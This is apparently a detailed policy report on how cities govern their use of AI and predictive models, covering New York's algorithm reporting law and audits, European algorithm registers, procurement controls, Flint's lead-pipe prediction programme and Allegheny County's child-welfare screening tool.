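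San José puts a similar method into practice. Departments send requests to its Digital Privacy Office, which approves low-risk tools quickly. For high-risk tools, the office does an impact assessment and requires a FactSheet, followed by testing and monitoring. The office has no separate budget line. In Tempe, Arizona, where the council made AI review mandatory in June 2023, the city's chief diversity officer joined the review of a public safety tool and helped propose limits on its use.

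Sorting requests also determines whether a city has enough staff time for full reviews. Suppose a city receives 200 requests a year, spends an hour sorting each one and gives 20 a full review of 30 hours. That takes 800 hours, a little under half of one full-time job. Full reviews of all 200 would take 6,000 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. A borough might receive only ten requests a year, but it would still need someone who could tell which were dangerous.

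The weakness of these reviews is that somebody has to ask for them. One of the seven cities built its review into a central online purchasing system and was fairly confident of catching every AI purchase that went through it, but no purchasing system will detect an employee opening a free chatbot in a browser. Another city tried an anonymous survey so that staff could report the tools they were already using without fear of punishment. Reviews can fail even where they are mandatory, as when Portland's police planned to use Copilot despite the city's prohibition.

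### AI added to software the city already owns

Six of the 19 employees said they had struggled to turn off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities relied on. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but replacing a video service is much easier than replacing the software that runs payroll or stores every employee's documents.

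Eslami and colleagues suggest contract terms that require vendors to announce new AI features and let the city decline them. They also suggest requiring contractors to disclose when they use AI in their work for the city, since a consultant's chatbot can expose city data just as an employee's can. These terms work mainly for new contracts. A city that signed a seven-year agreement in 2021 would have to wait until 2028 to add them unless the vendor agreed to change the contract earlier.

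*Insights on AI adoption*, part of a guide by the public purchasing nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership, describes procurement's role as limited because public bodies mostly buy standard licences, often centrally, and AI increasingly comes built into products they already have. A buyer can compare a vendor's standard terms with the city's requirements, but may have to either accept those terms or not buy the product.

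The Open Contracting Partnership also suggests, in *Hacks for better AI procurement*, using existing contracts to add new functions or run a pilot before starting a full purchase. A city can do this and still heed the warnings about piggybacking if it reviews the tool as carefully as it would in a new purchase. A pilot could also give the city test results it would otherwise lack when it signs a larger contract. The danger is that nobody outside the department hears about the new function until residents are already using it.

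### What better purchasing can prevent

Skilled buyers could have prevented several of the failures in these cities, for example by requiring a test before signing and forbidding the vendor to train models on residents' data. New York's MyCity chatbot cost far more than a typical cost threshold. A contract that tied payment to the chatbot's accuracy could have forced the city to measure it before the public did.

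Purchasing rules have less influence over tools that a city builds largely by itself, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. A contract also cannot correct 311 records in which residents of some neighbourhoods report problems late, make restaurant inspectors follow a ranking they distrust, or govern employees' use of personal chatbot accounts.

Some vendors are too large for one city to bargain with. The AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* argues that cities should impose binding conditions and reject or cancel contracts when companies don't meet them. This would work best where several vendors compete and the city can do without the product. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can delay or end negotiations, and that even a strict contract can't remove all risk. Machirori's *Time to reform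 the procurement of AI in local government* argues that UK councils can't change the market alone, and calls for a national taskforce to develop contract templates and advise councils with few resources.

Joint purchasing could give small governments some of that power. If one well-staffed government negotiated audit rights and an opt-out from new features, a borough that joined its contract would get both without hiring a lawyer. Shared contracts now often spread weak terms in the same way, so improving a few of them might help small governments more than sending each of them another template. The borough would still need someone to notice problems and use those rights.

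A city can directly regulate uses of AI that are dangerous whatever tool is involved. San José's policy prohibits real-time biometric identification, emotion analysis and social scoring, according to AGORA's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024). Somerville's proposed ban on AI-written police reports, which Cortez describes, would work the same way. An officer could still break that rule with a free chatbot, but a supervisor who found out could enforce it without asking what the tool cost or who approved the purchase.

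## Whether registers, reviews and audits give real oversight

A ban on AI-written police reports protects residents only if somebody outside the police can find out how officers write them. Many governments therefore publish an algorithm register, which lists the tools they use and gives facts about each. Some also review a tool before staff use it, or let outside auditors examine it afterwards. New York has tried all three since 2018 and found it much easier to get departments to list their tools than to get anyone to check them.

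### New York's task force and reporting law

New York City began by setting up a task force to study automated decision systems under *Local Law 49 of 2018* (2018), which the City Council passed in December 2017. The law exempted information from disclosure if releasing it would interfere with police operations, endanger public safety or reveal anything proprietary. The last exemption could cover almost any tool bought from a vendor.

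New York City's task force took almost a year to meet in public and 18 months to produce its report, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). At its suggestion, Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post for an officer to oversee the city's algorithms. The next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new technology office. New York's pace suggests that the one year in Portland's proposed moratorium may be too short.

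New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) requires every agency to report each year any algorithmic tool that it used at least once in the previous year. The technology office, which compiles the reports, divides the legal definition into three tests, and agencies can leave out a tool that fails any of them. The tool must analyse data by machine learning or a similar method, it must make decisions or help staff make them, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

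The fire department's building scores pass all three tests. A model calculates them, the department uses them to schedule inspections, and a late inspection can put people in danger. A spreadsheet that sorted the same buildings by age could delay an inspection just as long, but it would fail the first test because the law excludes spreadsheets by name. The law therefore covers some ways of making decisions and leaves out others that affect residents in the same way.

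Agencies also seem to read the third test differently. The youth department listed the free version of ChatGPT that it uses to shorten social media captions, and the environmental department listed its single use of Gemini to help make an icon. Neither seems likely to affect anyone's rights or safety. For residents, listing too much is safer than listing too little, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much the city relies on machine learning for serious decisions.

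### What the count of tools can show

Agencies reported 31 tools in 2022, 46 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 86 in 2025. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation calls the latest rise, of 56%, the largest so far, and presents it as a sign of greater transparency. A reader could as easily take it as a sign that agencies are using more AI. Both may be right, because the total changes for several reasons:

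tools this year = tools last year − tools dropped + tools newly adopted + older tools reported for the first time

Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies dropped 5 of the 55 tools listed for 2024, adopted 21 new ones, and reported 15 they had already been using but had not listed. The published count would rise by 31, to 86, but the city would be using only 16 more tools.

The city has also asked more offices to report. In October 2024 an official told the council that the technology office had worked with 45 agencies the year before and had just approached 24 more, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). For 2025, 58 agencies took part. Only two of them were new that year, and they listed two tools between them, so nearly all of the latest rise came from agencies that had taken part before. The reports give the month when each tool came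 into use, so an analyst could work out how many of the 31 extra tools were new rather than newly reported.

Of the 58 agencies, 39 reported no tools. That is plausible for the Public Design Commission or the Office of Collective Bargaining, but less clear for the Department of Parks & Recreation. Liu and colleagues wrote that their estimates of how slowly residents report fallen trees were informing the department's operational decisions. Reporting no tools isn't necessarily a breach, since the department may regard the estimates as research rather than as a tool, or may not have used them in 2025. But the public can't tell from a zero on the list whether an agency has no models, has models that it thinks fall outside the definition, or has never looked.

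### An inspection tool that nobody listed

The Department of Buildings shows how hard it is to challenge an agency's report that it has no AI tools. New York requires a facade inspection every five years for buildings over six storeys. According to a state audit reported by The Forum, a local newspaper, the department lets facade inspectors use AI to find defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection, but doesn't require them to disclose it. If a tool misses a crack, masonry could fall onto the pavement, so the public has an interest in how well these tools work.

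In October 2024 Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, asked why this tool was in the state's audit but missing from the city's list. Alex Foard of the technology office replied that each agency must decide what to report. He said the office gives guidance and sometimes discusses an agency's answers, but agencies certify that they have complied, "and so we accept that certification" (citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*). Gutiérrez asked Foard to go back to the department, and he agreed to look again.

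The department reported no tools for 2025 either, which may be lawful. Local Law 35 covers tools that "the agency has used", and building owners hire their own facade inspectors, so the department can argue that it has used none. That reading would exclude any AI that a private professional uses to meet a city requirement, even when the city relies on the result.

The law does not assign anyone to settle such a disagreement. It includes no penalty for leaving a tool out, no requirement to verify the reports and no way for residents to complain about an omission. It also lets agencies withhold information if disclosing it would endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

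### What the auditors found

The audit that Gutiérrez cited was published in 2023 by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits local governments as well as state agencies. It covered a sample of agencies from January 2019 to November 2022, including the police, the schools, the child welfare agency and the Department of Buildings. DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. Agencies had to report some of their tools each year but had no rules or guidance on how to use them.

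In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the state auditors found that the city had only partially carried out each of their three recommendations from 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. As of April, the city still had no finished requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for checking data quality, or system for monitoring accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had defined its terms, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But agencies took part in these assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". DiNapoli also said the city lacked a complete inventory of its tools and a formal process for hearing the public's concerns.

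The city's own progress reports had been more positive. In 2023 the Adams administration published a plan with 37 actions. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes the plan as an "ambitious, pioneering effort", and a spokesperson told City & State in November 2025 that the office had "addressed" 35 of the actions. This is consistent with the state auditors' findings, because an office can address an action by drafting a process that agencies remain free to ignore. Counting completed actions, like counting tools, therefore seems to be a poor way to tell whether anyone has changed how they use AI.

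Neither state audit forced the city to act. An auditor can publish a finding and follow up on it, as DiNapoli did, but his two reports came three years apart. In roughly that time, New York launched and shut down the MyCity chatbot, and its agencies nearly doubled the number of tools they reported.

Auditors can be more useful when they test a product. In December 2025, the city's comptroller, who is separate from the state's, audited the wider MyCity website. The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information, which no register entry would have revealed. But journalists had shown the same thing 21 months before the audit, and the chatbot's removal about two months after it was probably due more to their coverage.

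### The office that is meant to check

In November 2025 the council voted to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which could do what Local Law 35 doesn't require of anyone. The main bill passed 48 to 0, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025) lists the three resulting laws as numbers 188, 193 and 195. The laws require the office to write minimum standards for agencies and to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use. Gutiérrez says in the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) that the office will also take over the reporting under Local Law 35.

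The office can do much more than compile a list. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), it will assess a tool's risks before an agency starts using it, take questions from the public about particular tools, set up a complaints procedure, and carry out "corrective action". It must also send the mayor and council a summary of its assessments. If the office works as intended, a tenant who thinks a model is wrong about their building will be able to complain to it, and it will have the authority to follow up.

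The technology office opposed the bill in 2024. citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024) records Foard's warning that the bill might unintentionally dismantle work under way on risk assessments, and that the new office would take over some duties of the city's human rights commission. The second point is a real risk, because a resident with a discrimination complaint might not know which body to approach. The first looks weaker now, since the state auditors found in 2026 that the risk assessments were still in development.

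Others doubted that the laws were strong enough. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council that the bills didn't say what the standards should be or what an audit must examine. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer for the city, worried instead about speed and asked whether the office would leave room for testing low-risk tools. Writing detailed standards into the law would make it harder for a future mayor to weaken them, but would also make it harder for staff to quickly approve a harmless trial.

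The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that summer that work was moving ahead and the budget included six posts, but the city had announced nothing more when Route Fifty reported on the follow-up audit. It does not seem to have announced a launch by early December. All three laws depend on the office, so the standards and the list of assessed systems have to wait for it.

Six people may be too few. Based on the 2025 figures, each would be responsible for about 14 reported tools and nearly ten agencies, on top of writing standards and answering complaints. The true number of tools is presumably higher because the list has gaps. Gutiérrez, who sponsored the law, warned of this problem when the bills passed: "Without real staff, oversight becomes a slogan." This is also the argument for building capacity first, although the law starts with rules.

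### What a New Yorker can learn and contest

Until the office opens, someone affected by a tool has to rely mainly on the annual reports. By law, these reports must describe the tool and its purpose, but they need to include very little that would help a person challenge a result.

| What an affected resident might ask | What Local Law 35 requires the agency to report |
|---|---|
| Does the agency use a tool for this? | Yes, if the agency decides that the tool meets the definition |
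| What data does it use? | The type of data and its source |
| Who built it? | Any vendor's involvement, with a name "when feasible" |
| What do staff do with the result? | A description |
| How often is it wrong? | Nothing |
| Did it score or flag me? | Nothing |
| How can I challenge it? | Nothing |

The technology office has added some questions of its own. In the summer of 2025 it held four public sessions in Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. Those sessions led it to ask agencies to describe their data and vendors more fully, and to report how often they use each tool and how independently it operates. The public can now read more about the city's tools, which is a good result for so little effort, but the office did not add a question about error rates.

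For many tools, residents cannot learn from a public list whether a model has scored them. They would need a personal notice, which some agencies would say defeats the purpose of the tool. A family told that its child welfare investigation ranked high might reasonably panic, even though the score only leads to an extra check on the investigator. The objection is weaker when a score affects what a person receives, because someone who loses a benefit after a model flags them cannot challenge the model without knowing it was used.

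Complaint procedures fail in the same way when people don't know what to complain about. A separate New York law regulates software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. State auditors who examined the city's enforcement of it found that the responsible department had received only two complaints, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential breaches among the companies they checked (Hoodline (2026)). They called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law mostly concerns private companies, but the new office could also receive few complaints. As with fallen trees, that may mean there are few problems or that few people are in a position to report them.

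### Registers in Europe

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research that followed. An early critique by Cath and Jansen found that both cities had registered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud and predictive policing. Residents therefore could not use either register to learn about the tools most likely to harm people.

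Registers spread quickly. By 2024 there were 69 active ones worldwide, and the Netherlands had opened a national register for all levels of government in December 2022. But in research from 2024, Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaign groups, the readers best able to use the entries, told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use.

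The forms used for registers are part of the problem. The Dutch national standard has no separate field for training data, so an agency can describe the data it feeds into a model without mentioning the old investigations the model was trained on. Much of the bias in Rotterdam's fraud model began with such investigations. A standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, has a separate field for training data and an optional question about bias in the data. But cities adopt it voluntarily and answer in free text, so they can fill a required field with a vague sentence.

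Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for one into checklists and used them to assess two existing national platforms. Both had gaps, especially in their information on training data and risk assessments. The result is weak evidence about German cities, because neither platform is a municipal register and neither was designed to meet the checklists. In May 2026, only about two thirds of the entries on one of the platforms, the Marketplace of AI Possibilities, described systems in operation. According to the 2025 proposal, the same application also appeared on several German platforms under different names, so adding up their entries would count some tools more than once.

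Even a fairly full register entry leaves things out, as a study of one Dutch municipality shows. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a city it calls De Gemeente ("the municipality"), whose register covers 18 systems in use and two retired ones. From these, the researchers chose Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law, so it is not machine learning. New York's law might not require an agency to list it, but De Gemeente lists it as high risk.

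The entry would do well against a checklist. It names the datasets and the articles of law behind the rules, and explains how to complain. According to the entry, caseworkers make the final decision, and the city carried out two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

De Troya and colleagues then asked eight people from the city's staff, municipal ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how the system works in practice. They used a method from aviation and energy safety that traces who can control each part of a system and what feedback reaches them. An accident becomes likely when someone lacks either the power to correct an error or the feedback needed to notice it. The participants identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusal of benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance, and people's inability to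 contest wrong decisions.

The last of these can be true even though the entry describes a complaints procedure. Suppose whoever translated the law into rules made a mistake about how to count a student's part-time wages. The program tells a caseworker that the student doesn't qualify, and the caseworker agrees. The student complains, and a second official checks the file against the same program and reaches the same answer. The city has a caseworker with discretion and a complaints office, as the register states, but neither alerts the person who maintains the rules, so the next student gets the same refusal.

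The study had only eight participants, and none took part as a welfare recipient or as one of Avola's developers. It therefore identifies ways the system could fail but does not measure how often it does. It also suggests that ombudsmen are a more realistic audience for registers than individual applicants, for whom reading one is another administrative task when they have just lost an income. Dutch municipal ombudsmen answer to the city council, and the city has to cooperate with their investigations. An ombudsman who sees ten similar complaints can look up the program behind them and demand the documents.

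### When the police need permission

US surveillance ordinances that require a vote before the police may use a tool go further than registers. Boston's ordinance gives the city council the power to refuse, which New York's register never gave anyone. But Boston's police repeatedly went ahead without the required vote, so in practice the council could refuse only the tools the police brought to it.

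A 2020 New York law requires the city's police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but not to get the city council's approval. In 2022 the city's Department of Investigation found that the police had largely complied, but had described their tools in terms too general to tell the public much. The council responded with three more laws in 2025. One strengthens the department's oversight, another concerns transparency, and New York City Council's *Local Law 55 of 2025* (2025) requires a facial recognition policy and regular audits to check that officers follow it.

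Boston's permission rule and New York's published policies both rely on what the police choose to disclose. Regular audits could fix this, because an auditor can take a sample of actual facial recognition searches and check whether each had a proper reason. But an auditor can check only the tools they know about. A council would do better to combine the approaches. For example, it could refuse to pay for any surveillance contract it had not voted on, and ask an auditor to search police invoices for such contracts.

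### What national and state laws add

A city's own rules and oversight offices can disappear when the mayor or council majority changes, as New York's algorithms officer did. Laws made by higher levels of government are harder for a city to undo. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits as high risk. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and register their use in an EU database. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. In 2026, Peljto and colleagues still described the database as a future one.

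The Act will also leave gaps that resemble New York's. Entries on law enforcement and migration will go into a section that the public can't see. The definition of AI is also disputed. Peljto and colleagues note that the Commission's non-binding guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a method that is not AI. Chicago used that method to rank restaurants. On this reading, a European city could score welfare applicants with a logistic regression and not have to register it under the Act. The impact assessment may change little too, since De Troya and colleagues describe the existing Dutch version as an aid to internal reflection rather than something that outside auditors enforce.

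The UK introduced a national standard for describing algorithmic tools in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Councils can choose whether to publish records under it, even though nearly all the English councils in the Local Government Association's survey were using or exploring AI.

In the US, state law can set AI rules for cities and also stop them from making their own. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans social scoring by government bodies, including local ones, but it also overrides cities' ordinances on the use of AI. A council there may therefore be unable to copy Somerville's draft. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers unlawful or too burdensome. He also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would replace many state rules, but not those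 on how state governments buy and use AI. Governments' rules for their own tools therefore seem less exposed to that federal effort than rules for private companies, such as New York's law on hiring software.

### Whether early rules change decisions

No published evidence seems to show that an agency dropped or altered a tool because Local Law 35 required the agency to report it. The decisions that did change had other causes. New York closed its chatbot after press coverage and a budget gap, and Amsterdam ended its welfare model after a trial it had designed itself. In the seven-city purchasing study, a rule did change a decision. One official could reject a product because the council had made AI review a condition of approval, but Local Law 35 gives nobody that power.

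The best evidence for registers is their effect on the officials who fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks, and called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official who can't name a tool's legal basis may fix the problem or abandon the project before anyone outside hears of it. The register doesn't record such decisions, so its effect could be larger than it looks. But this effect depends on officials being willing to question their own work, and it offers the least protection where a department is determined to use a tool.

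Supporters of registers also argue, reasonably, that even if registers only record decisions, nobody can control a tool later without a record of it. Gutiérrez could ask about the missing facade tool because there were two public documents to compare. After Amsterdam ended its welfare model pilot, the model's register entry helped settle a disagreement over how the pilot had worked. In Rotterdam, journalists could rebuild the fraud model only because officials had accidentally left its training data in a file, and a city that wants outsiders to find its mistakes shouldn't depend on such accidents.

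This reply holds only if the records are reasonably complete, and a city could test that cheaply. In New York, 39 agencies reported no tools. Suppose ten of them have some. An auditor who picked five of the 39 at random and asked every team what software it uses would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Will County found AI in eleven departments by asking each of them. Other agencies might also look harder before certifying that they have no tools if they knew an auditor could visit.

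The records also need facts that someone could act on. A city could add each tool's error rate at its last test, the date of that test, and the name of an official who can correct a wrong result. An agency that had never tested its tool would have to write "not tested", and the council would then know which tools to look at first. Small governments could do this too, because a borough with four or five tools would need only one page.

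Under New York's new laws, once the office is working, residents will also be able to compare its list of assessed systems with the annual list of tools in use. If a tool appears only on the annual list, the office did not assess it before an agency began using it. At first this will be true of nearly every tool, since agencies were already using the 86 tools on the latest list before the office existed. The office may examine those as well, and whether it ever stops an agency from using one will be better evidence of oversight than the length of either list.

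## Whether findings from one city hold in another

Few governments can check every tool themselves, so most will rely on evidence from other places. A city might assume that a model will be as accurate as it was elsewhere, that a project will improve services as much, or that its departments will behave as another city's did. Any one of these assumptions can be right while the other two are wrong.

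A model will be about as accurate in a second city only if the records mean the same thing in both cities and relate to the outcome in the same way, and the outcome is about equally common. To get a similar improvement in services, the second city also needs staff who act on the model's results, a remedy that works, and similar room for improvement. A city that already sends its inspectors to the right places has little to gain. A finding about how governments behave can hold even in cities that use completely different models, as long as its cause is present. If cheap tools go unreviewed in one city because they fall below a cost threshold, the same should happen in other cities with such thresholds, but not in a city that reviews every tool.

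### One model at two base rates

Suppose two cities buy a model that catches 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The base rate is 20% in one city and 5% in the other.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 140 of 220 (64%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |

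The model distinguishes true cases from the rest equally well in both cities, but nearly three quarters of its flags in the second city are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 64% of flags were correct in the first city and still mislead the second. To match that figure while catching the same 35 cases, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 20 of the other 950 cases, or 2%. The city could raise the score needed for a flag, but the model would then miss more of the 50 true cases.

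A city can do this calculation before it buys anything. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of true cases the model catches and *f* its false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = *t* × *p* ÷ (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The vendor should be able to supply *t* and *f*. The city has to estimate *p* itself, and checking a random sample of 200 cases would easily distinguish 5% from 20%.

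Findings may not hold in a second city even if its base rate is the same, because *t* and *f* can differ. Suppose the second city also has a base rate of 20%, but its records lack a field that the model relies on, so the model catches only half of the true cases. It will miss 100 cases instead of 60, and only 56% of its flags will be right. Different laws can also change what counts as a true case. When Chicago adopted a new food code in 2018, it dropped the categories of violation that its restaurant model predicted. A city with a different code would have the same problem from the first day it used the model.

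Staffing and follow-up determine what the flags achieve. If a city has 220 flags but only enough inspectors for 60 visits, and chooses which flags to inspect at random, it will find about 38 of the 200 true cases. If the city cannot order repairs, residents may gain nothing from those visits, however accurate the model is.

### Flint's search for lead pipes

In 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it properly against corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city then had to replace the hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but didn't know which homes had them. Its records included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, many of them incomplete or wrong. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that predicts whether a home's line contains lead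 or galvanised steel.

The researchers first had to correct for a misleading sample. Early crews found lead at 165 of 171 homes, although city records had suggested about 40%. But officials had chosen homes with high lead readings or vulnerable residents, mostly in three neighbourhoods. A model trained on these homes would probably have overestimated how many others had lead. The researchers therefore persuaded the city to inspect a wider range of homes with a hydrovac, a truck that exposes a pipe with a water jet and a vacuum hose. An inspection could cost as little as $250, whereas a full excavation that found a safe pipe cost $2,500.

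The method repeats four steps. First, the model estimates the probability of a hazardous line at each home, mainly from the home's age, value and location, and moves the estimate towards the citywide average in areas with few past digs. Second, the method selects homes for cheap inspections, partly at random, favouring those whose results would most improve the model. Third, replacement crews go to the homes with the highest probabilities. Fourth, the researchers add what the crews found to the training data and update the model.

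Abernethy and colleagues had wide discretion over inspections but less influence over replacements, which were more politically sensitive. Up to September 2017, about 81% of replacement visits found a hazardous line. In a simulation using the same homes, the full method raised this rate to 98% and cut the cost of each successful replacement by 10.7%. The 98% is therefore an estimate of what the city might have achieved by following the method fully.

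But in 2018 a new contractor in Flint, the engineering firm AECOM, set the predictions aside. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), originally an article in The Atlantic, reports that crews had checked 8,833 homes by the end of 2017 and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them (70%). This is lower than 81%, probably because it includes the cheap inspections. By mid-December 2018, AECOM's crews had checked 10,531 homes and found pipes to replace at only 1,567 (15%).

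Mayor Karen Weaver had asked for work in every ward and for crews to dig at every house on selected blocks. Residents had complained when crews dug at a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. From January to August, crews made 1,220 excavations in the Second Ward and found hazardous pipes at 46 homes (4%). In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they made only 163 and found hazardous pipes at 156 (96%).

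Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, calculate what a low hit rate costs. They use $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for an excavation that finds a safe pipe. With a hit rate of *r*:

cost per hazardous line replaced = $5,000 + (1/*r* − 1) × $3,000

At a hit rate of 70%, each replacement costs about $6,300. At 15% it costs $22,000, because crews dig up more than five safe pipes for every hazardous one.

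The drop in the hit rate had other causes too. Earlier crews had worked in the areas with the most lead, and the city had fewer hazardous lines than experts had estimated. But after a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the city returned to the model in 2019, and Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate nearly recovered. That recovery would have been very unlikely if crews had simply been running out of lead pipes. Webb and colleagues built the model, so they have a stake in the result, but anyone can check the public excavation records.

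Even in Flint, the model was better at ranking areas than at predicting exact rates. In the five voting precincts where crews dug most in 2018, its predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines among 1,565 excavations, but crews found roughly 130. The model had correctly rated these precincts as low risk, but a city that used its predictions to budget would have expected more than twice as many replacements as were needed.

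The 2018 programme also let thousands of families learn for certain that their pipes were safe, a benefit the hit rate does not measure. CBS News later reported that the city said it had finished the work required by its legal settlement. The settlement did not cover vacant homes and let owners refuse, so hundreds of hazardous pipes may remain.

### What other cities took from Flint

The savings in Flint depended partly on local prices. Inspecting a home before sending a replacement crew saves money if the inspection costs less than the share of safe pipes multiplied by the cost of a wasted excavation. If 23% of the pipes on a list are safe and a wasted excavation costs $2,500, an inspection is worth up to $575, well above the $250 it cost in Flint. If 90% are safe, it is worth up to $2,250. But the hydrovac used for these inspections can't dig through pavement, and about a fifth to a quarter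 of attempts in Flint failed. In a city where most lines run under concrete, cheap inspections might not be available.

Toledo, Ohio, adopted the approach with federal funding, according to Route Fifty's *AI helps Toledo get the lead out* (2020). The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Lead-Free Water Challenge* reports that predictions helped the city move the expected end of its replacement programme from 2050 to 2027, though money and crews would also have affected that projection. BlueConduit, a company that grew out of the Flint work, has inventoried 6.6 million service lines in more than 350 communities, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. These figures show that many water systems wanted the method, but they don't measure how accurate its predictions were in each place.

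Federal rules gave local water utilities until October 2024 to publish inventories of their service-line materials, and allowed them to use predictions instead of digging. New York State publishes the method behind each entry, which offers a rare chance to check how water systems use predictive models, whoever built them. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) examined the 153 localities that had classified at least 100 addresses with a model. Of these, 75 recorded the same material for every address they had classified that way.

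Recording no lead at any model-classified address can be correct in a suburb built after the lead ban. In 68 of the 75 localities, the entries were consistent with what crews had found in the ground, or crews had checked too few lines to tell. In the other seven, crews had found lead but the model's entries showed none, although in Troy the difference could be due to chance. Five of the seven were the boroughs of New York City, which recorded all 43,215 of its model-classified addresses as non-lead. Of these, 7,782 were in buildings from before 1940. When crews checked other buildings of that age in the city, they found lead at about 13%. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 7,782 addresses would have lead lines. The seventh locality was East Rochester, a village 550 km away, which recorded no lead at 472 model-classified addresses, although its crews had found lead at nearly 10% of the 557 they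 excavated.

The audit can't show that Flint's method failed in New York, because Sohail names no vendor and the inventories don't reveal what the models predicted. A utility might have sent crews to every doubtful address and used the model's result only for clear ones, or its reporting system might have removed the uncertainty.

A city can adopt predictions without the follow-up that made them useful in Flint, where each excavation improved the next prediction. In 23 of the 153 localities, crews had physically checked no lines. Statewide, the number of model classifications of lead or possible lead rose by only three in fourteen months, from 28,971 to 28,974. Poughkeepsie may have overcounted its lead lines. It used a model to record lead at 82% of 7,189 addresses and had physically checked none of them.

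How researchers test a model also affects what a new city can learn from its accuracy. Abernethy and colleagues tested theirs on randomly chosen homes, some of which probably had neighbours in the training data. Webb and colleagues later kept whole neighbourhoods out of the training data, which is closer to a new city's situation. Sohail similarly held out blocks of New York City to test a simple model that used only location and building type. The test measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random lead line above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUC was about 0.73 with blocks one or two kilometres wide and about 0.64 with blocks of five or ten kilometres. There were fewer of the larger blocks, so distance may not explain the whole drop. But if accuracy can fall this much within one city, a figure from another state is weak evidence of local performance.

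A model's score also depends on what it has to predict. Sohail describes a study in which Pierre Goovaerts checked a different Flint model against 26,750 excavations. Its AUC was 0.9 for copper and for galvanised pipes but 0.6 for lead. Goovaerts then changed the method, which raised the figure for lead to 0.8. A city with little galvanised steel would need the figure for lead alone.

A city should therefore copy the way Flint's researchers collected data and updated their predictions, but train the model on data from its own pipes. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives similar advice, writing that the data, the methods and the probability at which a city acts all vary and "should be evaluated to suit local needs" (EPA, 2025).

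### Allegheny County's child welfare tools

In child welfare, the result depends partly on how a caseworker responds to a score, whereas whether a home has a lead pipe doesn't depend on who sees the prediction. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help workers decide which families to investigate. New York's ranking model applies to investigations that have already begun. A finding about the scores in one place therefore may not apply to the decisions in the other.

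*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the team's earlier analysis with an updated dataset and new data preparation instructions from the county. The main findings held, including that the Allegheny tool on its own would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers who used it. A smaller result changed, with the new data showing a slight rise in the share of reports investigated after the tool's introduction. This is good evidence that the main result was not an accident of one dataset, but it still covers only one county's workers.

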